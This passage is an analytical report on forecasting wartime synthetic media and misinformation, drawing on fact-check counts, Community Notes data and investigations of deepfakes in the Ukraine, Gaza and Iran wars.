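# Forecasting the information environment of the next major interstate war

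## What is being forecast, and from which wars

The information environment of a war is everything people can see, hear and check about it, and the channels that carry it. It includes news reports, official statements, satellite pictures, phone videos, and the social media feeds that mix them all. Forecasting it means estimating, before the fighting starts, what people will find online during the war and how much of it they will be able to believe. The case of most interest is a war between great powers, which are states with the military and economic strength to act far beyond their own region, such as the United States, China and Russia.

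Political scientists usually take their definition of interstate war from the Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816. As Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*, the regular armed forces of at least two recognised states must fight each other in sustained combat, and at least 1,000 of their military personnel must die within twelve months. Civilian deaths do not count towards this total. The project classifies a state's war against a non-state force outside its own borders separately, as an extra-state war.

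The forecast covers four things: the volume of synthetic media, both how many fakes circulate and how many people see them; how reliably viewers, experts and software can tell fakes from authentic material; how platforms respond; and what happens to public trust. These can change independently. A war might produce many fakes that hardly anyone watches, or a handful that persuade a large part of a country to stop believing real footage.

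### The vocabulary of wartime fakes

Synthetic media means images, video or audio made or substantially altered with generative AI. Early in the 2026 Iran war, synthetic videos showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning at sea. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*, reports that President Trump said he had called his generals to find out whether the videos were real.

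Recycled footage, the older and easier trick, is real footage from another time or place, or a clip from a video game, that someone passes off as the current war. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) contrasts the early Israel–Hamas war, when misinformation relied more on recycled or miscaptioned material, with a surge of AI-made content in 2026. Fact-checkers' counts suggest the same shift. However, Ward describes recycled clips still circulating alongside AI videos of the Iran war.

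A detector is software that estimates how likely it is that AI made an image, video or audio recording. It can pass a fake as authentic, or flag authentic material as fake, which is called a false positive. In wartime, a false positive can give whoever carried out a strike on civilians a technical-looking reason to dismiss the evidence.

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it has been edited. It helps people verify authentic material. The leading standard, C2PA, is named after the industry coalition behind it, and its records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program signs the record cryptographically, so that later tampering can be detected. A missing record does not show that a file is fake, because most files have none. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document abuses on video, told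 the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign images at capture, most AI models do not embed provenance data and most platforms do not display it. Alimardani said provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war.

An AI watermark is a faint pattern, readable by matching software but not noticed by people, that a generator adds to the pixels or sound of its output. It can survive some of the copying and screenshotting that strips attached data from a file. Generator makers choose whether to add watermarks, so a propagandist can use a generator without them.

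Community Notes, a system best known from the social network X, lets users write short pieces of context and attach them to posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. This report treats the notes as one way platforms respond to false content, and also as a source of data, because X publishes the data and researchers can count how many notes concern AI.

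The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain by dismissing authentic evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes are common. In the 2026 war, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than a hundred children, and AI-made images soon circulated alongside real photographs of the victims and their graves. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts then dismissed verified images as AI-made or recycled, on grounds such as the lighting being too good, and that these claims spread widely before fact-checkers confirmed the images. When the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a low-quality video on 13 March, users claimed to see a sixth finger on one of his hands and took it as proof that he was dead. Ward notes that the speculation persisted after Netanyahu released several more videos. These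 cases show that people try the tactic, but it takes experiments to measure how many minds it changes.

### Four wars

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The war is interstate by any definition and has not ended. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) shows little change in the front lines between May and November 2026. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators who met in Abu Dhabi that November agreed on a large prisoner exchange but stayed deadlocked over Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that in early December Ukraine's allies were preparing a common position for further peace talks.

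The Gaza war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel. A ceasefire took effect in October 2025, although Naharnet's *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (2026) reports that Israel has launched strikes almost daily since then. Hamas is not a state, so this is an extra-state war in the typology Sarkees describes. It is still relevant evidence because platforms, fact-checkers and audiences faced much the same tasks as they would in a war between states, at a scale few other recent wars have matched.

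On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites, and Iran answered with missiles and drones. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities before a ceasefire took hold on 24 June. The conflict may not count as an interstate war under the Correlates of War definition, because military deaths probably fell short of the threshold. Public tolls put Iranian deaths at roughly a thousand, including civilians, and Israel's losses were far smaller. The shortfall hardly matters for the study of online fakes. The war's length is a greater limitation, because twelve days gave fact-checkers and platforms little time to adapt and left researchers with a small sample.

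The 2026 Iran war began on 28 February with joint American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and it blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire on 8 April, and the war has since stopped and restarted more than once. The United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran in mid-April, lifted it in mid-June after signing an interim deal that allowed 60 days for negotiations, and reimposed it in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reimposes Blockade on Iran After Tehran's Attacks on Ships in Hormuz* (2026).

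By then the truce had collapsed. Holland and Alashray (2026), in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, reported Trump's declaration on 11 July that the ceasefire was over. American forces then bombed Iran for thirteen consecutive nights, according to Abdallah and Elwelly (2026) in *Iran says it still controls strait, not seeking talks*, until Trump halted the campaign in the last weekend of July. About five weeks later, on 30 August, American forces attacked what they called minelaying forces in the strait. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described these as the first US strikes since July.

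The war was still going on in December 2026, at a lower intensity than in its first weeks. On 7 December ABC News reported stalled talks, continuing exchanges of strikes, an American blockade of Iranian ports and Iranian claims of attacks on shipping. An American F-16 had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Unnamed sources soon blamed friendly fire, but the first official account came on 6 December. PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that US Central Command said on social media that another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. The delay left the public unsure of the cause for two days, even without fake content.

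None of the four was a war between great powers. Russia fought in one of them and the United States in two, each time against a much weaker state. Western governments arm Ukraine but have not sent their own armies against Russia's. China and Russia stayed out of the fighting over Iran, and The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reports that in early November they were warning against renewed military action. The last large war in which great powers fought each other directly was in Korea in the early 1950s, decades before online video. Any forecast about the next great-power war therefore has to extrapolate from smaller and more lopsided wars.

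### What makes a forecast testable

A resolvable forecasting question has a deadline and a public source that will settle it. For example, a forecaster could ask whether more than half of the fact-checks that a named organisation publishes about the war in its first thirty days will concern AI-made content. "Deepfakes will flood the next war" can never turn out false, because it doesn't specify what counts as a flood, who does the counting or by when.

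The forecaster answers with a probability. A sensible starting point is the base rate, the frequency with which the event occurred in comparable past cases. With only four wars, one different outcome can change the base rate substantially. An event that occurred in three of them has a base rate of 75%, but if it had occurred in only two, the rate would be 50%. The cases also overlap, since two of the four wars pitted Israel and the United States against Iran within nine months of each other.

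Once the answer is in, the Brier score grades the forecast. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, in the form that most forecasters now use, it is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives the fact-check question a 70% chance of a yes scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no. Lower scores are better, with zero perfect and one the worst possible. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the answer.

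A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Over many such questions, a well-calibrated forecast of 70% averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Lower scores are better, so this is only a little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% but announces 90% to sound decisive averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%.

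Some war analysts already work roughly in this way. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a weekly newsletter on the war in Ukraine, gives a probability of 80–95% that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has culminated, meaning that it has run out of the strength to keep advancing. The previous issue had listed four conditions that would lower the estimate. The newsletter checked each of them against the new week's data, found that none had been met, and reported that one of its October judgments had failed its own test. This is much more disciplined than most commentary, but it has two weaknesses. A range is awkward to score, since a failed forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 at 80% and 0.90 at 95%. The newsletter also grades its own forecasts, whereas a public source would settle a resolvable question.

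Forecasts about a great-power war may also never be scored, because the war may never happen. A question that begins "if the United States and China go to war" can be scored only if they do. Questions about current wars, or about the next smaller one, resolve sooner, so forecasters can use them to test a method before anyone has to rely on it.

### What the evidence measures

Each kind of evidence from the four wars covers only part of what it is used to estimate. Counts of fact-checks and Community Notes measure how much AI-made content people chose to check, which may be quite different from how much circulated. Investigators can trace a fake to its maker and report how many views it drew, but only for the cases they pick, which tend to be spectacular. The Reuters Institute cites one such case, in which the Tehran Times, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted an AI-made satellite image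 of a destroyed American radar in Qatar and drew almost a million views.

Controlled tests measure detection most directly. Researchers give software or human viewers a set of files of known origin and count the mistakes. The error rates may not hold for footage from a real war, which is usually blurrier, shorter and more heavily compressed than the test files. Accounts from working investigators fill part of that gap. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that the spread of fakes does not affect his team's investigations but does slow them down, a delay that an accuracy score would not measure.

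Platforms' published rules record what the companies promised, while audits and enforcement records give some indication of what they did. Experiments on trust measure how beliefs change after people see a fake, or after someone warns them about fakes, usually within a single sitting. Surveys reach far more people, but they measure self-reported trust, which does not always predict how people behave when a video appears in their feed. The deadlines for many older predictions about deepfakes have passed, so anyone can check how accurate the forecasters were.

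## Counts from fact-checkers and Community Notes

Professional fact-checkers and the X users who write Community Notes were already working before the 2026 Iran war, so their records allow a comparison between that war and the months around it.

### How EDMO compiles its figures

The most useful monthly series comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which runs an EU-funded fact-checking network. Members include the news agencies AFP and dpa, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle and specialist sites such as Spain's Maldita.es. Every month the series' editors, who work at the Italian fact-checking outlets Pagella Politica and Facta, send the members a questionnaire. They use the answers to count the fact-checking articles published that month, both in total and by subject, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. They also count the articles on content created or manipulated with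 AI.

The AI share is the number of articles on AI content divided by the number of articles on all subjects. For June 2025, EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) gives 147 out of 1,502, or 10%. EDMO also publishes a share for each subject, but its briefs on June 2025 and March 2026, the opening months of the two wars with Iran, do not give the number of war articles that concerned AI. A forecaster would most want that number, and estimating it takes some arithmetic.

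In most months in the table below, 30 to 38 organisations answered the questionnaire, so the totals depend partly on which ones replied. In mid-2026 EDMO turned its briefs into longer reports and expanded the questionnaire to more than 70 organisations, some outside the EU, according to its *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). The counts still cover only the EU and Norway, so the new figures are comparable with the old ones.

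EDMO's chart of the AI share starts in March 2023. EDMO called June 2025's 10% a record, so every earlier month must have been lower. In the table, the ranges and the figures marked ≈ follow from EDMO's reports of rises, falls and records. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Month | All fact-checks | On AI content | AI share | Share on war with Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2025 | — | — | below 10% | — |
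| May 2025 | 1,760 | — | below 10% | — |
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | 14% |
| July to September 2025 | 1,441 to 1,517 a month | — | 12% or less | — |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | — |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% | — |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | — |
| January 2026 | — | — | 20% | — |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | — |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | 39% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | — | 11% to 20% | 11% |
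| May 2026 | — | — | ≈11% | ≈3% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | 1% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% | — |
| August 2026 | — | — | below 15% | ≈0% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | 1% |

The AI share doubled between June 2025 and January 2026. EDMO (2025) reported a record 12% for October, then a new record of 14% for November. Since January 2026 the share has ranged from 11% to 20% with no clear trend. Jornal Económico's *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026) reports that it fell in April and May and rose in June and July.

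The share of fact-checks about the war changed much faster. In March 2026, the first full month of the Iran war, 665 articles were about it, or 39% of the total. The number fell to 174 in April, according to EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026), and to 18 by June. The ceasefire of 8 April must explain much of that drop. However, American forces resumed their strikes on 30 August, and EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) counts only 17 articles on the war in September. Figures for Italy alone suggest little changed in October, when three of 133 articles were about the war, according to IDMO's *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026).

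Ukraine's share of fact-checks has held up far better, at 10% in June 2025 and 9% in September 2026, despite a dip to 5% in March 2026, when the Iran war took up much of fact-checkers' time. Gaza's share fell from 5% in September 2025 (EDMO, *Extremist forces keep flooding Europe with disinformation*, 2025) to 1% in February 2026. It returned to 5% in March, and EDMO thought the Iran war had probably brought attention back to Gaza.

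### Whether war raised the AI share

EDMO attributed the June 2025 record to the twelve-day war. It suggested that realistic AI video had become easy and cheap to make and that real footage was scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of missile impact sites. Both explanations are plausible. The scarcity of footage matters for forecasting because governments at war often restrict filming.

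The share kept rising after the June war ended and set a record in December with no new war under way, which weakens the idea that war is the main cause. EDMO's *La désinformation générée par l'IA progresse et crée des réalités parallèles* (2026) attributes the rise to causes that do not depend on a new war. It notes that emotional, realistic fakes can earn money on social media and polarise debate, and that larger campaigns, including Russian war propaganda, increasingly use AI because it makes convincing fakes quickly and cheaply.

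In January 2026, before the war on Iran began, the AI share was 20%, the same as in March. January had several political crises, which are listed in the title of EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). A run of political crises can apparently raise the AI share as high as the opening of a major war can. Lighter events can also raise it. The share rose to 15% in June 2026, when only 1% of fact-checks concerned Iran, and EDMO thought that AI-made videos of football fans at the World Cup probably drove the rise.

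March looks more unusual in absolute numbers. EDMO's *La désinformation utilise les JO d'hiver pour diffuser des fausses nouvelles anti-ukrainiennes* (2026) counts 211 articles on AI content in February, many of them about Winter Olympics athletes or fake pictures of politicians with Jeffrey Epstein. March had 338, an increase of 60%, while the total number of fact-checks rose by 35%. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that people used AI extensively to make propaganda for both sides of the war. Examples include a picture of an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and images of Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes.

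The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much of the war's fact-checked false content was AI-made. Subtracting the 665 war articles from March's 1,690 leaves 1,025 on other subjects. If AI content made up 17% of those, as it had in February, they would account for about 173 of the 338 AI articles, leaving 165 for the war, or 25% of the war articles. If other subjects had instead kept January's 20%, the war's AI share would also have been 20%. So fact-checks on the Iran war probably concerned AI somewhat more often than those on other subjects, but the difference was too small to move the overall share by more than a few points.

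Even the three-point rise from February to March calls for some caution, because the articles are whatever 30-odd newsrooms chose to publish, and a different set of respondents could shift the share by a similar amount. If the articles were a random sample of false stories, the rise would be a little over twice its standard error and would seldom occur by chance.

### Synthetic media against recycled footage

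*Ballistic Fakes*, the Israeli Internet Association's study of the twelve-day war, covers 592 fact-checks in 17 languages from 50 organisations in 23 countries, according to the Jerusalem Post. More than 70% of the false content was real material with a false date, place or description, and about a fifth was AI-made. Video made up 84% of the total and text 3%.

The recycled clips were often old and unrelated to war. A 2015 video of a firefighting drill in China circulated as an Iranian attack on the oil refineries in Haifa, and a 2009 photograph of a Chinese hotel fire as a missile strike on Tel Aviv. The AI-made items included a video of an Israeli soldier begging Iran for mercy and an image of an Israeli F-35 fighter supposedly shot down over Iran. Most of the false content exaggerated destruction. Ruined buildings and infrastructure appeared in 44% of it, and explosions, fire or smoke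 appeared in 39%. Some items showed both.

The researchers also judged that 72% of the false content mainly helped Iran and that 24% could have helped Israel. Of the AI-made content, 90% helped Iran. The imbalance is large enough that a forecaster should expect heavier AI use by the side with more to gain from exaggerating its successes. These figures do not show who made the items, because a content creator in a third country who wants clicks can produce the same video as a state propagandist.

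The headline of EDMO's brief on the same war, that AI-generated content led the false news for the first time, seems to conflict with this. EDMO based that claim on circulation, as its members named AI-made videos of the war as the false content that spread most widely in June. A few very popular AI videos can top that list while recycled clips make up most of the items fact-checkers handle.

If a fifth of EDMO's 212 war articles in June concerned AI content, as in the association's worldwide sample, that is about 42 articles. The remaining 105 AI articles are 8% of the 1,290 on other subjects. The war would then have raised AI's share of EDMO's June articles by less than two percentage points, from about 8% to 10%. The effect was larger if fact-checkers in the EU met proportionally more AI content than the worldwide sample, which is possible.

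There are fewer counts for the first weeks of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. EDMO began its AI series a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 it recalled that people had spread false stories about earlier wars mostly with videos and images taken out of context, but it gave no percentage. For Gaza, the series does give an upper limit, since fewer than 10% of fact-checks on all subjects in October 2023 featured AI content. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also describes AI content as a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled images in the early days of that war, but gives no count.

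Ukraine is useful for a different reason. The same war has continued while the tools changed. By February 2026 fact-checkers were debunking AI-made videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering, and in September 2026 AI images and videos of men being dragged off to the front went viral in many European countries. The war did not change comparably, which supports the view that the availability of cheap generators affects the spread of AI fakes more than the fighting does.

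On a rough reading of these counts, AI content made up a marginal share of wartime fakes in 2022 and 2023, about a fifth in June 2025, and probably between a fifth and a quarter in March 2026. Most of the change came before the second war with Iran. Most of what fact-checkers dealt with was still recycled or miscaptioned material and older tricks such as video-game clips.

### Community Notes on X

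For a similar purpose, a Brookings analyst searched Community Notes, including the many that never became visible on a post, for AI-related terms and calculated the percentage that contained at least one. The analyst used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to help draw up the list of terms. It includes "deepfake", "AI-generated" and "synthetic media", product names such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, and broader words such as "chatbot", "bot" and "bots".

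Around the 2024 US presidential election, 1.5% of Community Notes contained an AI-related term. In the two months before Brookings published its analysis, early in the 2026 war, the share stayed at about 7% to 8%. After the war began, users wrote more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI, and mentions reached their highest level since generative AI tools became widely available.

The timing resembles EDMO's. Brookings traces a steady rise over two months, with surges after the attack on Bondi Beach in Sydney and around violence connected with US immigration enforcement in Minnesota. The share was already high when the war began. The 5,000 notes cover every subject on X, since the list has no terms related to Iran. If one note in twelve mentions AI, they imply about 60,000 notes in total over the same weeks.

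The keyword method both overcounts and undercounts notes that identify synthetic content. "Bots" matches notes about automated accounts, which may have posted nothing synthetic. "Bard", "palm" and "Claude" are AI products but also have other meanings, so they can match notes unrelated to AI. A note correcting a false claim that a real video is AI-made counts the same as one exposing a fake. A note that describes a clip as "fake" or "computer-generated" without using a listed term goes uncounted. Brookings cautions that a mention of AI does not mean anyone used AI, and that people may be calling true content AI-made because it is inconvenient.

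These errors affect the level more than the trend. A list that wrongly catches notes about bots would have done so in 2024 too, so false matches cannot easily explain a fivefold increase. Growing suspicion could inflate the trend, however, because as people learn how good AI video has become, more of them will write "this is AI" under authentic footage, and the count will rise even if the number of fakes does not. Separating a rise in suspicion from a rise in fakes requires checking a sample of the posts.

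Brookings also found that the percentage of notes that raters judged helpful declined as mentions of AI grew, but this does not show that AI content caused the decline. Raters may have had more notes to get through, since the number of volunteers does not necessarily grow with the volume of misleading posts, or they may have found war claims harder to agree on. Most of the notes that Brookings counted never appeared under the posts they described, so the count measures how often users raised the question of AI and is a poor measure of how often other people on X saw a warning.

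### What the counts leave out

Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are spreading, that they have a realistic chance of settling, and that their own audience is likely to see. Geography clearly affected the sample in *Ballistic Fakes*. The Jordanian organisation Misbar produced 134 of the 592 fact-checks, more than twice as many as AFP, which came next with 64. Only two groups were really active inside Israel, and they published 58 checks between them, mostly in Hebrew and none in Arabic. A different mix of organisations would have found different fakes, and perhaps a different share made with AI.

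Fact-checkers' capacity is a tighter limit on the counts. EDMO (2025) counted 1,760 fact-checks in May 2025, when no new war was under way. Its network published 1,690 in March 2026, during a very large wave of false content. War articles partly replaced others, as members published 437 more articles in total than in February but 228 fewer on other subjects. Even if ten times as many fakes had circulated in March, the total could hardly have been much higher, because the same people would have been writing the articles. A share is therefore more informative than a count, although it is also affected if fact-checkers find AI fakes quicker or more interesting to write about.

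EDMO also counts overlapping articles, so six members debunking the same video in six languages add six to the total. Fakes that spread to several countries therefore count for more than those that stay in one, and wordless video of explosions crosses borders more easily than most content.

Some AI content never enters the figures because nobody recognises it. The Jerusalem Post notes that in many cases watermarks, detection tools or searches for earlier versions exposed the June 2025 fakes. Without such traces, a fact-checker may be unable to establish how a video was made, and may call it false or unproven without mentioning AI. The counts are therefore most complete for fakes that leave traces. As generators improve, a flat AI share could mean either that the mix has stayed the same or that more AI content is going undetected.

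ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers fact-checks worldwide, gives higher figures than EDMO. It found AI involvement in 252 of 883 claims from January 2026 (29%, against EDMO's 20%) and in 94 of 379 from May (25%, against EDMO's 11%). ImageWhisperer draws its claims from Google's index of fact-checks and says that Google's Gemini model sorts them into categories. The report is a weaker source than EDMO because software classifies the claims and the number of claims more than halved between April and May.

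The two sources disagree on whether the AI share rose or fell between January and April, as well as on its level. ImageWhisperer reports that AI-involved claims dropped by 68% from April to May, when the total fell from 867 to 379. That implies that about a third of April's claims involved AI, more than in January, whereas EDMO's April share was below its January share. A forecast question that says only "the AI share of fact-checks" could therefore resolve either way, so it has to name the organisation and its method.

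### What this supports as a forecast of volume

A major war that began now would almost certainly bring AI-made images and video from its first days, in amounts that European fact-checkers would notice. This happened in both wars with Iran, and the tools are now cheaper and better than they were in June 2025. AI content would very likely account for at least a tenth of fact-checks about such a war in its first month.

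It would also be a mistake to extrapolate the steep rise of late 2025 in a straight line. The share had doubled in the seven months to January 2026, and a linear forecast made then would have put it above 30% by the autumn, but in September it was 15%. Recycled footage is free and available within minutes of the first explosion, and it has remained more common than AI video even as AI video has improved quickly. I expect it to remain the larger category in the first month of the next war, though I am less confident than I was a year ago because much of the best AI content may now go unrecognised.

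The EDMO and Brookings counts can support a forecast of a share, from a named source and over a fixed period, but not a forecast of how many fakes will exist or how many people will see them. The counts depend on the number of fact-checkers and of volunteers on X, and an AI video with millions of views counts the same as one that a few hundred people watched. For EDMO, the best period is the first full calendar month, because by the third month of the Iran war its members were writing so few articles about the fighting that a handful of stories could have decided the result.

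## Investigations of who made the fakes and how far they spread

Investigations of particular cases identify who made the fakes and how many views they got, which tallies of fact-checks leave out. Investigators mostly find campaigns that are big or careless, so these cases are better evidence of what producers can do than of what most of them do.

Those who make the fakes are roughly of three kinds: states and their armed forces, people who earn money from views, and people who want their side to win. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) lists similar groups for the Iran war and adds extremist groups in Europe that use the war to stir up hatred of Muslims and Jews.

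### Ukraine: from one deepfake to dozens of flags

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the Russian invasion, hackers inserted a message urging Ukrainians to give up their weapons into a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker. The same day, a fake video about a minute long appeared on a hacked Ukrainian news site, according to Michigan Public (2022). It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, cites metadata showing that the file was created two hours before it reached Telegram. Users of the Russian social network VK then spread it further.

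The deepfake of Zelensky capitulating failed. Ukrainian officials had warned of such a trick for weeks, and Zelensky filmed a reply. Reuters' *Deepfake footage purports to show Ukrainian president capitulating* (2022) describes a poorly edited clip that was widely ridiculed. Fortune (2022) estimated that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake, because it required the right data, long training runs and painstaking manual editing.

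Russian fakes in 2026 are far more numerous and less ambitious. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) examines 35 videos from June to August that appear to show Russian soldiers in Ukrainian towns and villages, usually raising a flag. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front line and where Bern works, suspected AI in all 35, and commercial detection software rated at least ten as AI-altered with high confidence. Ukraine still held most of those places at the end of August.

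These clips serve as proof of capture. Ukraine's National Guard says that Russian soldiers enter the edges of villages in pairs to film themselves with a flag, and usually die there. A generated video serves the same purpose without risking the men. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on 9 November, which found that units often fake videos because their commanders are under pressure to show progress. An unnamed source described a claim being passed from a colonel up through the generals to President Vladimir Putin, by which time the troops were already retreating.

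In July a Russian military blogger posted a video in which an oddly large soldier with a flag appears outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, then vanishes from the frame. A week later Russia's defence ministry claimed the village, while Ukraine's General Staff said Russian forces were 10 kilometres away. In October commanders prematurely told Putin that they had taken the town of Dobropillya, and the ministry circulated a clip of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly hangs from the pole by a different edge.

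It is less clear how far Moscow directs this. Bern calls it a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. At least four such videos of Kostyantynivka appeared on 3 and 4 July, as Putin was claiming large gains there. A Putin aide said that Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July. But Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, told the Financial Times that individual units make the clips on their own initiative. Both accounts could be true if units fake videos to satisfy their superiors and the ministry finds the results useful. Similar fakes are therefore likely from any army that rewards claims of success without checking them, even if its leaders don't order the fakes.

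Other Russian videos target Ukrainian morale. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers*, citing AFP, reports that dozens of AI clips of soldiers surrendering or weeping near Pokrovsk drew millions of views in November 2025. In March 2026, new TikTok accounts posted AI-made videos of soldiers complaining that Ukraine had sent 300 troops to the Persian Gulf. Such clips can be recycled after the event they were made for. Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) records one circulating again in September 2026.

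The closest successors to the 2022 deepfake are videos from August 2026 in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appear to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, found that the videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The most popular fakes about Iran have drawn hundreds of times as many views.

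### Governments in the wars with Iran

A state that plans a strike can prepare fake footage of it in advance. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners, between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 p.m., an X account posted an AI-made video of the explosion at the gate. The earliest genuine footage that *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) found on X appeared one minute later. Several international news outlets republished the AI-made video before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

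Fittarelli and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced the post to a network of more than 50 false accounts, which they named PRISONBREAK. The accounts dated from 2023 but made 99.5% of their posts after January 2025, mostly during office hours in the Middle East. Once the bombing ended, the accounts told Tehran's residents that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners.

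Fittarelli and colleagues judge that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. Their best evidence is the timing, since few outsiders would have known about the strike. They do not make a firm attribution because X does not give researchers the account data that could settle it, and they think it is possible but less likely that an American agency was responsible.

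In 2026 the Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted a fake satellite image. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, found that it was apparently altered from a real picture of the American naval base in Bahrain taken in February 2025. Three parked vehicles stood in exactly the same places in both images, and Google's watermark detector showed that a Google AI tool had generated or edited the fake.

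Governments also publish AI content without hiding that it is AI. Iran's embassies turned to jokes and memes in 2026, including a video in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire. Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second appeal to Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the pictures were real and the voice was AI-made.

The White House posted its own series of war videos in March. *GT investigates* (2026), from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing Washington, describes them as AI-generated. Its examples mix real strike footage with clips from Hollywood films, a cartoon and a video game, and editing of this kind does not need generative AI.

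The best-known Iranian videos are Lego-style animations featuring Trump and Netanyahu. A self-described student group called Explosive Media makes most of them, but The Strategist's *What to learn from Iran’s outperformance in its meme war* notes that others attribute them to an institute linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Global Times cites a BBC interview in which the group's representative called the Iranian government a customer. Nobody mistakes these animations for footage, so a fact-checker may have nothing to correct.

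### People who earn money from views

X shares revenue with users whose posts attract enough attention. In March 2026 its head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to exploit those payments. Outsiders cannot check the figure because X does not publish how many accounts take part or what they earn. Consistent with that claim, X announced that it would suspend payments to users who posted undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict.

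Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that viral AI content was "basically a money printer". He estimated that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. A 30-second video from a good generator cost roughly $6 in August 2026, so at that rate it would need between 500,000 and 750,000 verified views to pay for itself. Most clips never get that many. Copying a clip that has already succeeded is cheaper, which may be why BBC Verify found a single fake of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts.

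DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 connected channels, in English and Russian, that used AI-written scripts and synthetic voices. Five of them also used synthetic newsreaders. Most of the news was real, but the channels mixed in invented events, such as the destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. Several covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2025, then moved together to Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. The operators seem to have been looking for whichever conflict would draw the most views.

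The channels had 1.8 billion lifetime views, but that total may include views of older, unrelated videos and so overstate the reach of the AI content. Some of the channels were years old, the oldest dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone repurposed them in 2025. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the channels' owners received any of the revenue.

### Partisans, and how fakes change hands

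Partisans are the hardest producers to study, because someone who makes a fake out of conviction leaves no payments or shared office hours to trace. They appear in the investigations mostly as distributors. Fakes also pass easily from producers with one motive to distributors with another.

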